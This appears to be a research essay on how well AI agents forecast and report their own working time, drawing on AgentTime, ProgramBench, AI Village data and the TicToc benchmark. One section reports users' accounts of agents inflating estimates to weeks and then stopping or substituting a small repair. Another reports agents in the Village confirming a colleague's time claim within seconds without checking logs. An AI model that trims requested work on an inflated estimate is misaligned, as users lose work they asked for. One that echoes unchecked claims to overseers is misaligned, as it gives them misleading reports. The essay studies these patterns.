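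An agent that must start with a forecast commits to a number before it has looked at the program. The number then stays in its context, where it could affect how long the agent works. A second ProgramBench study avoided this by asking Opus 5 and Sol for forecasts in separate sessions. Before forecasting, the agents saw either the task alone, the task with its documentation, or both plus a sandbox where they could try the program. Neither agent's forecasts became consistently more accurate with more information, and Sol predicted longer times the more it saw. Committing to a number before seeing the program is therefore probably not the main reason for the bad forecasts.

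The range of tasks probably matters most. Suppose an agent knows only that exam questions take it about 2 minutes and program rebuilds about 60, and always gives one of those two answers. Its exponent would be 0 among the rebuilds alone, because its forecast never changes, but close to 1 across both kinds of task. ProgramBench contains one kind of task and the full suite contains many, so the same limited knowledge could produce a low exponent in one study and a high one in the other. In an extreme case, Sol often stopped after about half an hour on ProgramBench whatever the program, which left very little variation in running time to forecast.

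Chance also flattens the slope, because no forecast can predict the part of the running time that varies from run to run. If half of the variance in log runtime is luck, even an agent that knows its typical time for every task will have a slope of only 0.5. Research on people has a similar problem. Studies often find that people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, warn that this may partly be a statistical artefact. For the ProgramBench agents, luck would have to make up about three quarters of the variance to lower a perfect forecaster's slope to 0.24. That seems too much, since Bai and colleagues measured only a roughly twofold spread between repeated runs, so the agents' guesses on ProgramBench probably did change little between short and long tasks.

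Anyone could check the effect of range, since the run data from AgentTime are public. One would fit the exponent separately within each benchmark. If it stays near 0.9 among the suite's 14 ProgramBench tasks, the newer agents can tell a long rebuild from a short one. If it drops to about 0.2, they can only tell a rebuild from an exam question. (Fourteen tasks would leave a wide margin of error, but 0.2 and 0.9 are far apart.)

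Agents also seem not to account for their harness. *Your agents are not time aware* reports that Fable's forecasts for ProgramBench tasks differed by no more than 20% between Claude Code and Codex. The post also reports that GPT-5.6 takes about two and a half times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. As with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on Garikaparthi's jobs, the forecast stays about the same when something that affects the running time changes.

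### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents that overestimate their running time still underestimate their token use. Bai and colleagues asked their eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 software problems. The models could explore the code first and had a worked example to follow. All eight forecast too few tokens, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never rose above 0.39. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents at each step of a task how much more of their budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete.

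GPT-5 forecast too few tokens for Bai and colleagues and too many seconds for Garikaparthi, though on different tasks. Both errors can occur together if the model greatly underestimates its speed. Suppose an agent expects to write 10,000 tokens in 12 minutes, or about 14 tokens per second. If it actually writes 20,000 tokens at 80 per second, it will finish in about 4 minutes. Its token forecast will have been half the actual number, and its time forecast about three times the actual time. According to *Your agents are not time aware*, agents do tend to underestimate how fast they generate text.

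The comparison is imperfect because most of the tokens Bai and colleagues counted are input, with the same context counted again at every step, and models read tokens much faster than they write them. But the models also underestimated their output tokens. A simple test would be to ask one agent to forecast both tokens and time on the same tasks. If it forecast too few tokens but too many minutes, its overestimate of time could not come from expecting too much work.

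### People err the other way

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half met that prediction. A second group predicted they would finish everyday chores, such as fixing a bicycle, in 5.0 days and took 9.2.

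The students' thesis predictions were biased, but they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did. In this respect the students were more like Sol on the full suite than like the ProgramBench agents, although their errors ran in the opposite direction from Sol's.

The students underestimated and the agents overestimated, but the students were predicting a date and the agents a running time. A student may spend exactly the hours he planned on a thesis and still finish three weeks late because of exams and illness, whereas an agent has nothing else to do. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on how students estimate their work, separates these two kinds of prediction and notes that researchers disagree on whether people generally over- or underestimate their time on tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen likewise find that underestimation is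 not the more common result in psychological studies. So agents' overestimates are the reverse of the planning fallacy, but may not differ in direction from people's estimates for short desk tasks.

Buehler and colleagues traced the students' optimism to how they made their predictions. When students thought aloud, 71% of their remarks were about their plans for the project and 7% were about how earlier projects had gone. The bias disappeared in an experiment that had students connect their past experience to the new prediction. Other people expected students to finish later than they actually did.

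An agent forecasting its own work is in some ways closer to those outside observers. It usually starts a session without any record of its earlier runs, so it can't draw on them. Garikaparthi recommends that developers log how long each type of task takes and consult the log instead of asking the model. An agent could also read such a log before forecasting, which would give it the kind of experience that corrected the students' forecasts.

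## Whether the forecasts copy human working time

AgentTime asked agents directly about their own running time. Users more often see unrequested time estimates in plans, and these can be much further off. Eivind Kjosbakken, writing in Towards Data Science in August 2026, described a chatbot feature that Claude Code estimated at "3-4 weeks of work" and that took one day. In May, Clinton Stark reported in Stark Insider that Claude had estimated 6 to 8 hours of coding for one phase of a project and then finished it in about ten minutes. The blogger subaud (2026), in *Claude Code in a Crunch*, complains that Claude expects a 90-second task to take 30 minutes and a sprint of a few days to take weeks.

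Counting five working days to a week, the estimates with exact figures are about 15 to 50 times too high, while the average overestimate in AgentTime was between 1.3 and 3 times. Selection explains some of the difference, because people are more likely to write blog posts about extreme estimates. But Claude may also have been estimating how long a human would take. People write plans with phases and weeks for human teams, and a request to plan a feature doesn't say who will build it. Three or four weeks could be a fair estimate for a developer who also has meetings and other work, and wrong only as a forecast of Claude's own running time, which the user didn't request.

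### Asking about "you" or about a human

If so, the estimate should change when the question names who will do the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in a preliminary study with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked the models how long it would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional" to complete a task. The models could not use tools or start the work.

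Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small changes in wording had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. This rules out the simplest version of the imitation explanation, in which the models give the human duration whoever the question is about.

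The models' estimates of how long a human would take resemble the plans that users complain about. If Fable 5 and Sol overestimated their own running time here by the same factors as on the earlier AgentTime suite (three and seven), their estimates for a human were about 12 times Fable 5's actual running time and 21 times Sol's. These ratios are near the lower end of those in the users' cases, which supports the idea that a plan given in weeks is an estimate of human working time.

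Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but the expected advantage grew to roughly tenfold on long ones. The researchers grouped the tasks by the model's own estimate for a human, which exaggerates the trend somewhat, since a task can land in the top group because that estimate happened to be high. Agents also overestimate their running time most on short tasks. Imitation of human working times explains this well, because a model that expects to take as long as a person on a small job will finish far ahead of its forecast.

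The most extreme example is a job to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, which is 4,000 hours or about two years of full-time work. Sol forecast 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a human. On ProgramBench, which consists of jobs like this, Sol often stopped after about half an hour. If it also stopped then on this job, its forecast for itself would be eight times too high, and its forecast for a human would be more than 8,000 times its running time. The models' forecasts for themselves, exactly eight hours and four hours, may reflect human habit, since they equal a full working day and half a working day.

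The models also sometimes justified their estimates for a human by naming the person who had first done the job, but for their own estimates they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. This difference is consistent with the estimates for humans coming from accounts of real projects, though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a number.

### How well models know human durations

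A model can copy human working times only as accurately as it can estimate them. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates against real working times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The company ran the test because it wanted to use Claude to estimate how long people's tasks would take without AI. The tasks came from Jira, a program teams use to track their work, and each had both a developer's estimate and the time actually logged.

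On a log scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the logged times at 0.46, and the developers' own estimates at 0.67. When Anthropic compared only the order of the tasks from shortest to longest, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Estimating was harder for Claude because it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar work had taken them. The developers' estimates may also have influenced the logged times, since someone who has promised to fix a bug in four hours may pace the work to take that long.

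Claude overestimated the short tasks and underestimated the long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. Giving it ten tasks with their true times as examples raised the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true times only slightly, to 0.48, and made its ordering of the tasks slightly worse. The examples could still have corrected Claude's general tendency to overestimate, because neither score changes if every estimate is three times too high.

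Rewording the question had little effect here too. Anthropic asked about the same 1,800 conversations in several ways, for example by describing the worker as an "employee with appropriate skills" or as a "skilled professional". The logarithms of the answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between wordings. Claude therefore estimates how long a task takes people fairly consistently, but much less accurately.

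In February 2026 METR reported a much higher correlation, 0.83, also calculated on logarithms. It had collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same results without AI. To check these estimates, METR obtained human estimates for 34 of the transcripts. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own, and another estimated the other eight from the resulting code changes and issue reports. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were longer.

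METR compares this 0.83 with the 0.67 that Anthropic's developers achieved, but the developers were predicting logged time, while GPT-5 was matching other people's guesses about work that nobody had done by hand. GPT-5 could also see the code, so it didn't have to predict how much work there would be. An agent writing a plan does have to predict this, so its position is more like Claude's with the Jira tasks.

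GPT-5's errors may not fully explain its tendency to overestimate. METR notes that its staff specialise in their work and so finish it faster than a generic experienced engineer would. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful when the user had given up without complaining, which added hours for work that produced nothing.

Epoch AI used a similar method on 7,524 code changes to Codex, with data running to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long one engineer would need to make a change without AI. They agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but for a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A high thinking setting, tested on 20 of the changes, moved the median estimate by only about 10%.

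| Study | What the model's estimates were compared with | Correlation on logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logged working time | 0.46 |
| METR | People's estimates | 0.83 |
| Epoch AI | Other models' estimates | 0.95 to 0.98 |

The models' forecasts correlate most strongly with one another and least with real working time. The tasks and models differ between comparisons, so the table doesn't prove that models share a mistaken view of human work. But agreement between models is weak evidence that any of them is right, since they learned from much of the same text.

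Models are better at ordering tasks by length than at judging their absolute length, and their estimates of how long people take can easily be off by a factor of two or three. In AgentTime, agents' forecasts of their own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, so models may not estimate human durations much better than their own. When a plan quotes weeks, some of the error may come from misjudging how long a person would take, in addition to wrongly assuming that a person will do the work.

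### When an estimate makes the job smaller

A user can easily ignore a wrong estimate in a plan, but an agent may also act on it. Users describe agents that finish the first phase of a plan in minutes, estimate one or two weeks for the second, and stop to ask whether to continue. Others describe an agent that says fully reorganising the code is out of scope for the session and makes a small local repair instead. In such cases the agent leaves undone work that it could have finished in a few hours.

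An estimate could plausibly have this effect because it stays in the agent's context. Once the agent has written that a job would take three weeks, starting it in the same session looks unreasonable, and in the training text people usually postpone or divide jobs of that size. A deadline could make this worse. subaud reports that Claude behaves differently when told that a demo is tomorrow morning or something must ship today. An agent that estimates two days for a ten-minute feature might drop the feature to meet a deadline it could have met easily. As subaud points out, Claude can't tell a tight deadline from a generous one if its estimates are always wrong.

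These users' reports don't establish that the estimate caused the agent to choose the smaller job. The agent may have avoided a large change because it is more likely to break something and because a person has to review it, which can take far longer than writing it did. The agent may also have been following instructions. Claude Code's prompt in December 2025 included instructions to avoid over-engineering and to make only changes that were "directly requested or clearly necessary". An agent that chose the smaller job for one of these reasons could still mention weeks of work to justify it.

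There is little controlled evidence on whether writing a forecast changes how much work an agent does. Only the first of the two ProgramBench studies made agents write a forecast before starting, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that the studies also used different models, so comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of the forecast. GPT-5.5 usually stopped long before its forecast time had passed, but without comparable runs that had no forecast, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have done more or less work.

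A better test would give an agent a request that allows either a quick repair or a thorough one. Half the runs would include a note that the thorough repair would take a developer three weeks, and the other half a note that an agent had done it in 12 minutes. If the agents chose the quick repair equally often in both groups, the duration would probably be an excuse for that choice. If the three-week note led to more quick repairs, correcting the estimate would help more than hiding it.

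### Claude Code's rule against estimates

Anthropic at one point dealt with the problem by forbidding time estimates. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the hidden instructions as of 9 December 2025, has a section headed "Planning without timelines" that tells Claude to give concrete steps and leave the scheduling to the user. It forbids timelines like "this will take 2-3 weeks", so Anthropic evidently knew of the estimates that users complain about. The same sentence bans "we can do this later", which suggests that the company saw timelines and postponed work as related problems.

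The wording changed over the following months. Another version explicitly covered estimates for both Claude's own work and users' projects. In *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy from early 2026, Claude should merely "avoid" giving time estimates or predictions. A few lines earlier, the same prompt describes Claude as "highly capable" and able to help users complete ambitious tasks that would otherwise take too long. Under the same instructions, Claude should let the user judge whether a task is too large. Anthropic probably wrote this because Claude had sometimes turned down or trimmed big jobs, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often that happened.

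Anthropic has probably removed the rule since then. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a catalogue that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, has no entry for a rule on time estimates in its versions of 17 April and 22 June 2026, though both list the instruction about ambitious tasks. The catalogue gives only a name and a short description for each piece of the prompt, so another piece could still contain a few words about estimates.

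A month later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced a much larger cut, of over 80% of Claude Code's prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Anthropic's general reason is that newer models have better judgement and need fewer rules. The announcement doesn't mention time estimates, and Anthropic had apparently removed the rule months before. An evaluation that grades code also wouldn't normally catch a bad estimate in a plan.

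The removal of the rule may not explain all the complaints. Kjosbakken, Stark and subaud all published after the April catalogue, but subaud wrote only a week after it and was already so used to bad estimates that they had become "background noise". Some of those estimates may well date from when the rule was in force.

Like ChatGPT's rule against estimating future work, this one can only hide the error. A model that leaves "2-3 weeks" out of its reply may still treat the job as three weeks of work when deciding how much to attempt. The rule could help indirectly, because a number the model never writes can't influence its later steps, but a model that reasons before it replies may write the number in its reasoning. The rule also leaves users without an estimate when they need one, for example to decide whether to wait for an agent or go to bed.

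### What imitation leaves unexplained

Copying of human working times best explains why the models plan in working weeks and why, on short tasks, they predict that they will take as long as a person. It also fits GPT-5's tendency to choose the harder-looking task as the slower one. It does not explain why the models' forecasts for themselves on long tasks are about a tenth of the human figure but usually still too high.

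The models may arrive at that discount by starting from the human duration and shortening it too little, as people often do when they adjust a figure they already have in mind. Or they may estimate each step of the work and assume too slow a pace, which would fit the lists of steps they give as reasons. A third possibility is that they repeat durations reported for AI agents instead of human ones, since people had written a great deal about how long agents take by 2026, and models could have trained on that text. Those durations would still tend to be too high, because many of them describe older, slower agents.

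The answers about "a frontier AI agent" favour this last possibility a little. Both Fable and Sol predicted that they would be only slightly faster than such an agent, so their forecasts for themselves may be little more than estimates for AI agents in general. That would also explain why forecasts barely change with the harness. The forecasts for OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, also support this possibility. Both models predicted that a human expert would do better there than a coding agent. Copying human durations alone would not explain this exception for desktop work, but drawing on written accounts of AI agents could, because many describe agents clicking on the wrong button.

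Copying human durations also does not explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept forecasting about an hour and a half on ProgramBench. Its programs range from small tools to the source code of the PHP programming language, and people would need vastly different amounts of time to rebuild them. If the models had copied those times, even shortening each by the same proportion, their forecasts should have varied much more.

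Serving the same model several times faster would show whether it knows its own pace or whether one of these possibilities explains its forecasts, since only a model that knows its pace should shorten them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave that experiment to future work, along with testing whether telling an agent its generation speed would improve its estimates.

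## How agents estimate the time a finished task took

Estimating how long a finished task took should be easier than predicting it in advance, because the record of the work is already in the agent's context. The agent doesn't have to guess how many steps the task will need or how often a test will fail. Leading agents do estimate finished tasks much better than future ones, but mainly when that record contains times.

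### Estimates without any timing information

Garikaparthi ran a retrospective test with no time cues. After each reply, the model received the task and its reply again and had to estimate how many seconds the reply had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for replies that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for replies that had taken 27, but Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence, citing a correlation of −0.06 between the model's estimates and the actual times.

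That correlation is identical to the one for OLMo3-7B's forecasts, so it may not describe the retrospective estimates. The task pairs are better evidence that the models learned little from doing the work. The models were about as bad at picking the slower task of a pair after completing both as before starting.

Garikaparthi calls the OpenAI models' estimates plausible for a human, but GPT-4o's estimate of 42 seconds is hard to explain as a copy of human working time. GPT-4o wrote for 8 seconds, which at 50 tokens per second comes to 400 tokens, or about 1,400 characters. Most people would need several minutes just to type that much, so 42 seconds is much too short for a person, as well as too long for GPT-4o. Garikaparthi's other suggestion, that these models have learned that AI replies take time, fits better.

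The agents' estimates were less accurate for the six longer jobs with tools. The estimates below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published ratios by the actual times.

| Job | GPT-5 took | GPT-5 answered | GPT-4o took | GPT-4o answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 s | 11 min | 8 s | 10 s |
| Debug a project | 44 s | 5 min | 12 s | 30 s |
| Analyse data | 41 s | 3 min | 10.3 min | 30 s |
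| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 30 s | 10.3 min | 30 s |
| Refactor old code | 67 s | 31 min | 10.2 min | 6 s |
| Write a test suite | 57 s | 5 min | 10.2 min | 12 s |

GPT-4o never estimated more than about 30 seconds, although four of its runs lasted ten minutes. A time limit probably ended those four, and they may have left little text. The wording of the question suggests that GPT-4o saw only its final output when it made the estimate. If so, it could easily have mistaken a stalled ten-minute run for one that took ten seconds.

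GPT-5 mostly erred in the other direction. It forecast 8 minutes for the refactoring job, finished in 67 seconds, and then reported that the job had taken about half an hour. Doing the work did not make either model's estimates accurate. Across the six jobs, GPT-5's typical deviation factor was about 9 before the work and 7 after it, while GPT-4o's rose from under 4 to about 13.

### Removing the evidence in stages

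Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested stronger agents on 23 AgentTime tasks. Ten came from CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces the results of published research, ten were GPQA science questions, and three came from TUA-Bench, which tests work in a terminal. Each agent had already finished the tasks without any instruction about how long to work. The researchers then asked, "How long did it take you to complete this task?", and collected two independent answers in each of five conditions:

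1. The agent continues a copy of its finished session, with its usual tools and one that returns the elapsed time.
2. The agent continues a copy of the session with only its usual tools.
3. The agent continues a copy of the session with every tool disabled.
4. The model receives a transcript rebuilt from the session's log, with no harness and no tools.
5. The model receives the rebuilt transcript without timestamps and other explicit time cues, and without its earlier reasoning.

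The agent's estimates were almost exact when it had the elapsed-time tool. This result mainly serves as a check on the method, since the agent only has to repeat the number the tool gives it. Removing that tool, then all the other tools, and then the harness made little difference to accuracy. The errors grew only when the time cues were removed.

| Typical deviation factor | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
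|---|---|---|---|
| Time cues present | about 1.4 | 1.07 | under 1.1 |
| Time cues removed, all 23 tasks | about 2.6 | 5.38 | about 2.6 |
| Time cues removed, 13 tasks without the science questions | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Time cues removed, 10 science questions (calculated) | about 4 | about 24 | about 6 |

The figures for Fable and Astra with time cues are calculated from the reported growth in their errors, which was 1.9-fold for Fable and 2.5-fold for Astra. A deviation factor of 1.07 is very good, since it means missing by about 40 seconds on a ten-minute task.

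The last row follows from the two above it. Because the average is a geometric mean, the logarithms of the deviation factors add up:

23 × log(all tasks) = 13 × log(other tasks) + 10 × log(science questions)

For Sol, this gives a typical error of a factor of about 24 on the science questions and 1.7 on everything else. The missing time cues can't fully explain the difference. An agent answering a science question spends most of its time reasoning, and the researchers removed that reasoning along with the time cues. This left little more than a question and an answer, which look much the same whether the agent thought for ten seconds or ten minutes.

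Removing only the times and keeping the reasoning would separate the two effects, but outside researchers can't easily do this because the reasoning is encrypted and they can't search it for mentions of time. The other 13 tasks are therefore the fairer measure of what an agent loses without a clock. On those tasks, the tool calls and their results still show how much work the agent did, and the estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0.

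In their introduction, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead attribute most of the error to "short questions padded to the requested time". But they say elsewhere that these runs had no requested time, so there should have been no time to pad them to.

The agents also differed in how readily they gave a number. Without the cues, 29 of Astra's 46 first replies contained no estimate, compared with 8 of Fable's and none of Sol's. The researchers then asked once more for a best guess. Sol, which always gave an estimate, was the furthest off. If Astra held back because it had no evidence, that was the right response, although an accuracy score gives no credit for it. It was also more useful to a user than a confident figure like ChatGPT's 7 minutes 42 seconds for a mile that nobody ran.

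When transcripts were stripped of time cues, agents' estimates of how long a finished task took were hardly more accurate than their forecasts. Fable's and Astra's forecasts on the full suite were about as accurate as their estimates from the stripped transcripts, and Sol's forecasts were more accurate than its estimates. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ.

### Where the times come from

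Some time cues cover only a small part of a task. A test report gives only the time the tests took. In Codex, a command's output includes its running time, which SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, compares with the time the whole call took. An agent that only added up these test and command times would leave out the time it spent thinking and writing. On ProgramBench that was more than 80% of the total, so the agent's estimate would be less than a fifth of the true time.

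Subtracting one timestamp from another avoids this problem, because the difference includes everything that happened between them. Timestamps appear in file listings, build logs and the logs of git, a program that records changes to code. Sol's 7% error is much too small for an agent that only added up tool durations, so Sol was probably subtracting timestamps.

Subtracting timestamps still misses any time before the first one. An agent that thinks for five minutes before running its first command may leave those minutes out, which is a serious error on a ten-minute task. This could be why Fable was less accurate than the others even when it could see the cues. When Fable has a set time to work, it often thinks before checking the clock, then counts from that first check.

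According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. An agent with tools can also check the current time, but that helps only if it can work out when the task ended, since a user may not ask until the next morning. The times already in the transcript are usually enough, which is presumably why disabling the tools did so little harm.

Longer runs usually produce more text, so even a transcript without times gives some indication of how long the run took. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the researchers counted the visible events in each transcript. On a logarithmic scale, the count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The correlations for the agents' own reports were slightly lower, at 0.86 and 0.48. Counting the events without reading them would have ranked the runs about as well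 as the agents did.

However, counting events isn't enough to estimate a task's time in minutes. Sixty events might take ten minutes on one deployment and an hour on another, and estimates that use the wrong rate can still correlate well with the actual times. Codex's lower figures may partly reflect how similar its runs were, since most of the preliminary studies used ProgramBench, where Sol's running times varied little.

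In the AgentTime project's first analysis, the agents' reports still had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after allowing for transcript length. The project took this as a sign that agents track more than the number of tokens. They may, but those transcripts were full of timestamps, and reading them would have produced the same correlation. In the later paper, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko write that the correlations don't establish whether the reports contain any information about running time beyond what transcript length provides.

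### Reading the record or remembering the work

One way to test whether an agent remembers working is to give the model the transcript of a run in a new request, outside the original session. If doing the work had left some impression of how long it took, estimates made in the original session should be more accurate. They were hardly more accurate, so the agents seem to infer the time from the transcript.

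This result is unsurprising given how these systems work. When a session continues, the harness sends the transcript to the model again, as it does in a replay. Providers may store intermediate calculations from earlier requests for reuse, but those calculations depend on the text, not on how long it took to produce. So the original session has very little that the replay lacks, apart from the harness and its tools.

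In an earlier round of the project, estimates became significantly worse when the model received the transcript outside its harness, and the errors then doubled when the researchers removed the times. The later study used newer agents and included the model's reasoning in the replays, and either change could have closed the gap. The replayed transcripts in the earlier round may have been less complete, so the gap doesn't show that the agents had a memory of working.

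Each agent in the later study estimated only its own runs. A good next step would be to have Fable estimate Sol's runs from their transcripts, and Sol estimate Fable's. If each did as well on the other's runs as on its own, the estimates would not depend on self-knowledge. Researchers could also alter the timestamps so that a 20-minute run appears to have lasted an hour. An agent that relies on the timestamps should then answer "60 minutes", even if the transcript contains only 20 minutes' worth of work.

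### Idle time and borrowed estimates

Both kinds of experiment cover one task at a time. In the AI Village, which the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025, agents work alongside one another for weeks. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that each agent has its own computer and that they share a group chat, where they receive goals such as organising an event. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* records about 233,000 events, including the moments when an agent chose to wait or pause. The timestamps come from the Village's software, so researchers can use them to check what the agents wrote. AI Digest advises treating an agent's account as a claim rather than as the truth.

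The AgentTime project's first analysis used this dataset. When timestamps were present, the agents accurately estimated how long they had worked. The average gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled across 6,070 pauses in which the agents had chosen to stay idle. The analysis doesn't include the absolute size of the error, so the error can't be compared directly with the deviation factors in AgentTime.

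The length of a pause is hard for an agent to estimate because it writes nothing while idle. During ordinary work the transcript grows, so even an agent that reads timestamps poorly can tell a long stretch from a short one. But a five-minute pause and an hour-long one may each leave a single entry. GPT-4o's stalled jobs and the science questions without their reasoning are also hard to estimate because most of the time passed without leaving any text the model could use.

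An agent can also lose the evidence for an estimate when it relies on notes. After every 40 actions, the Village's software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember and start afresh with those notes. Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but drop the uncertainty about them. A note that a spreadsheet took 80 minutes could remain for weeks without the timestamps needed to check it.

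An agent can also lose its early timestamps when Claude Code summarises a full context. Few of the 23 retrospective tasks probably ran long enough for that. An agent that has worked for two days may have lost those timestamps, and could estimate less accurately than these results suggest unless it looks up the start time in a file.

In the Village, estimates also spread from one agent to another. After an agent saw another agent's estimate, its own came within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

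The figure was only about 8% too high, so it did no harm. The quick confirmation is more worrying, because an agent may use a colleague's number as another time cue without checking a log. Kozobarich observed that agreement between agents in the Village "begins to feel like evidence", even when they all got the claim from the same place. If three agents give a manager the same answer about how long a job took, the manager may have only one independent estimate.

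### What this means for the missing-clock explanation

The missing-clock explanation fits estimates of finished tasks better than it fits promises or forecasts. It predicts small errors when the context contains the time and large errors when it doesn't, and the AgentTime agents showed this pattern. Adding the clock also worked without any retraining. Timestamps therefore appear to be nearly enough for this kind of estimate, at least with the agents of late 2026, although Garikaparthi argues that adding them from outside is not enough and that models need deeper changes.

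But in ordinary use, an agent's logs usually contain timestamps, which is why Sol can report how long a finished task took to within 7%. When the same agent forecasts a task's duration, with the same harness and tools, it is typically off by a factor of 3.8, and a clock can't correct that. The lack of a clock therefore best explains errors about chat replies, idle pauses and transcripts that have lost their timestamps.

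Accurate reports could still improve forecasts indirectly, because an agent that can time its finished work could itself keep the log of running times that Garikaparthi recommends.

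## Acting as though no time has passed

When a user asks how long a finished task took, leading agents can usually work it out from the timestamps in their logs. In most work, though, nobody asks about time, so the agent has to notice unprompted that time has passed. For example, a user might return to a chat and ask for two seats for the evening film three hours after the agent checked which seats were free. If the agent doesn't notice the gap, it will confidently offer seats that may be taken.

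A message that arrives after a week looks the same to the model as one that arrives after a minute, unless something marks the gap. Either way, the old list of seats appears just above the new question.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) calls this "temporal blindness" and describes two opposite mistakes it causes. An agent may rely on a stale result, or it may repeat a lookup whose answer can't have changed, such as the radius of the Earth.

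### When to look something up again

To measure both mistakes, Cheng and colleagues built TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent with tools. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-made examples, and the researchers checked those that passed a first filter. Each ends with a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Whether it should depends on how old the result is and how quickly the facts change. The 76 scenarios include facts that change slowly, moderately and quickly, and each conversation has three versions with different time gaps before the last question.

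| How fast the facts change | Examples | Short gap (average) | Middle gap (average) | Long gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules, city populations | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel rooms, parcel tracking | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Share orders, restaurant waiting times | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

One of the fast scenarios gives the agent a tool that reports the wait for a table at a restaurant. The tool returns 25 minutes, and the user then asks whether a party of four could be seated within half an hour. If the user asks three seconds later, the agent should say yes. After three hours the old figure is useless, and the agent should call the tool again. After three minutes either choice is defensible. An airline's baggage rules change more slowly, so the agent can rely on a result from three minutes ago, and probably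 even one from three days ago.

Cheng and colleagues had at least five people, a mix of students and paid online workers, judge whether the model should answer directly or call the tool in each version. People could also say that they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers discarded whole batches of judgments from people who repeatedly wanted a fresh lookup after a short gap but not after a long one. They then kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which people clearly agreed. The models therefore faced only the easier decisions, and cases like the three-minute wait for a table may well have been dropped.

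The score is the average of two rates: how often a model calls the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it does not call the tool when people didn't want it to. A model that always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses scores 50%.

Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just over 55%. They could hardly have done better, because the three versions of the restaurant conversation are word for word identical once the timestamps are removed, and a model can go only by the topic. The low scores reflect missing information and don't show whether the models would judge time well if they had it.

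The researchers then put a timestamp on every message. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often in both groups of cases, including those where people saw no need. The timestamps seem to have made these models more inclined to check, but not much better at judging when a check was worthwhile.

### Where the timestamps get lost

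To use the timestamps in the restaurant conversation, a model has to notice them, subtract one from the other, judge how fast waiting times change, and act on that judgment. Subtraction is not the main difficulty, because most models did no better when Cheng and colleagues also stated the gap outright, for example "2 minutes passed". The few that improved gained no more than four percentage points.

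Many models fail before that, because they rarely consider time in their reasoning. Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in only 1% to 3% of the reasoning they wrote before deciding, and used even general words such as "date" or "hour" in only 9% to 16%. Some small models also failed at the last step. In a quarter of all cases, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters concluded in its reasoning that it should answer directly, but then called a tool. The larger Qwen3 models rarely did this.

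The models may have used conversation length as a substitute for elapsed time. They called tools more often in conversations with more turns, with or without timestamps, even among conversations with similar time gaps. This works when longer conversations take more time, but it fails when a user sends two messages three months apart.

A one-line reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. A longer instruction with two worked examples considerably improved the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the others. In one example, a sensor in a plant pot shows that the soil is wet. Five minutes later the agent can assume the soil is still wet, but after four days it should check again.

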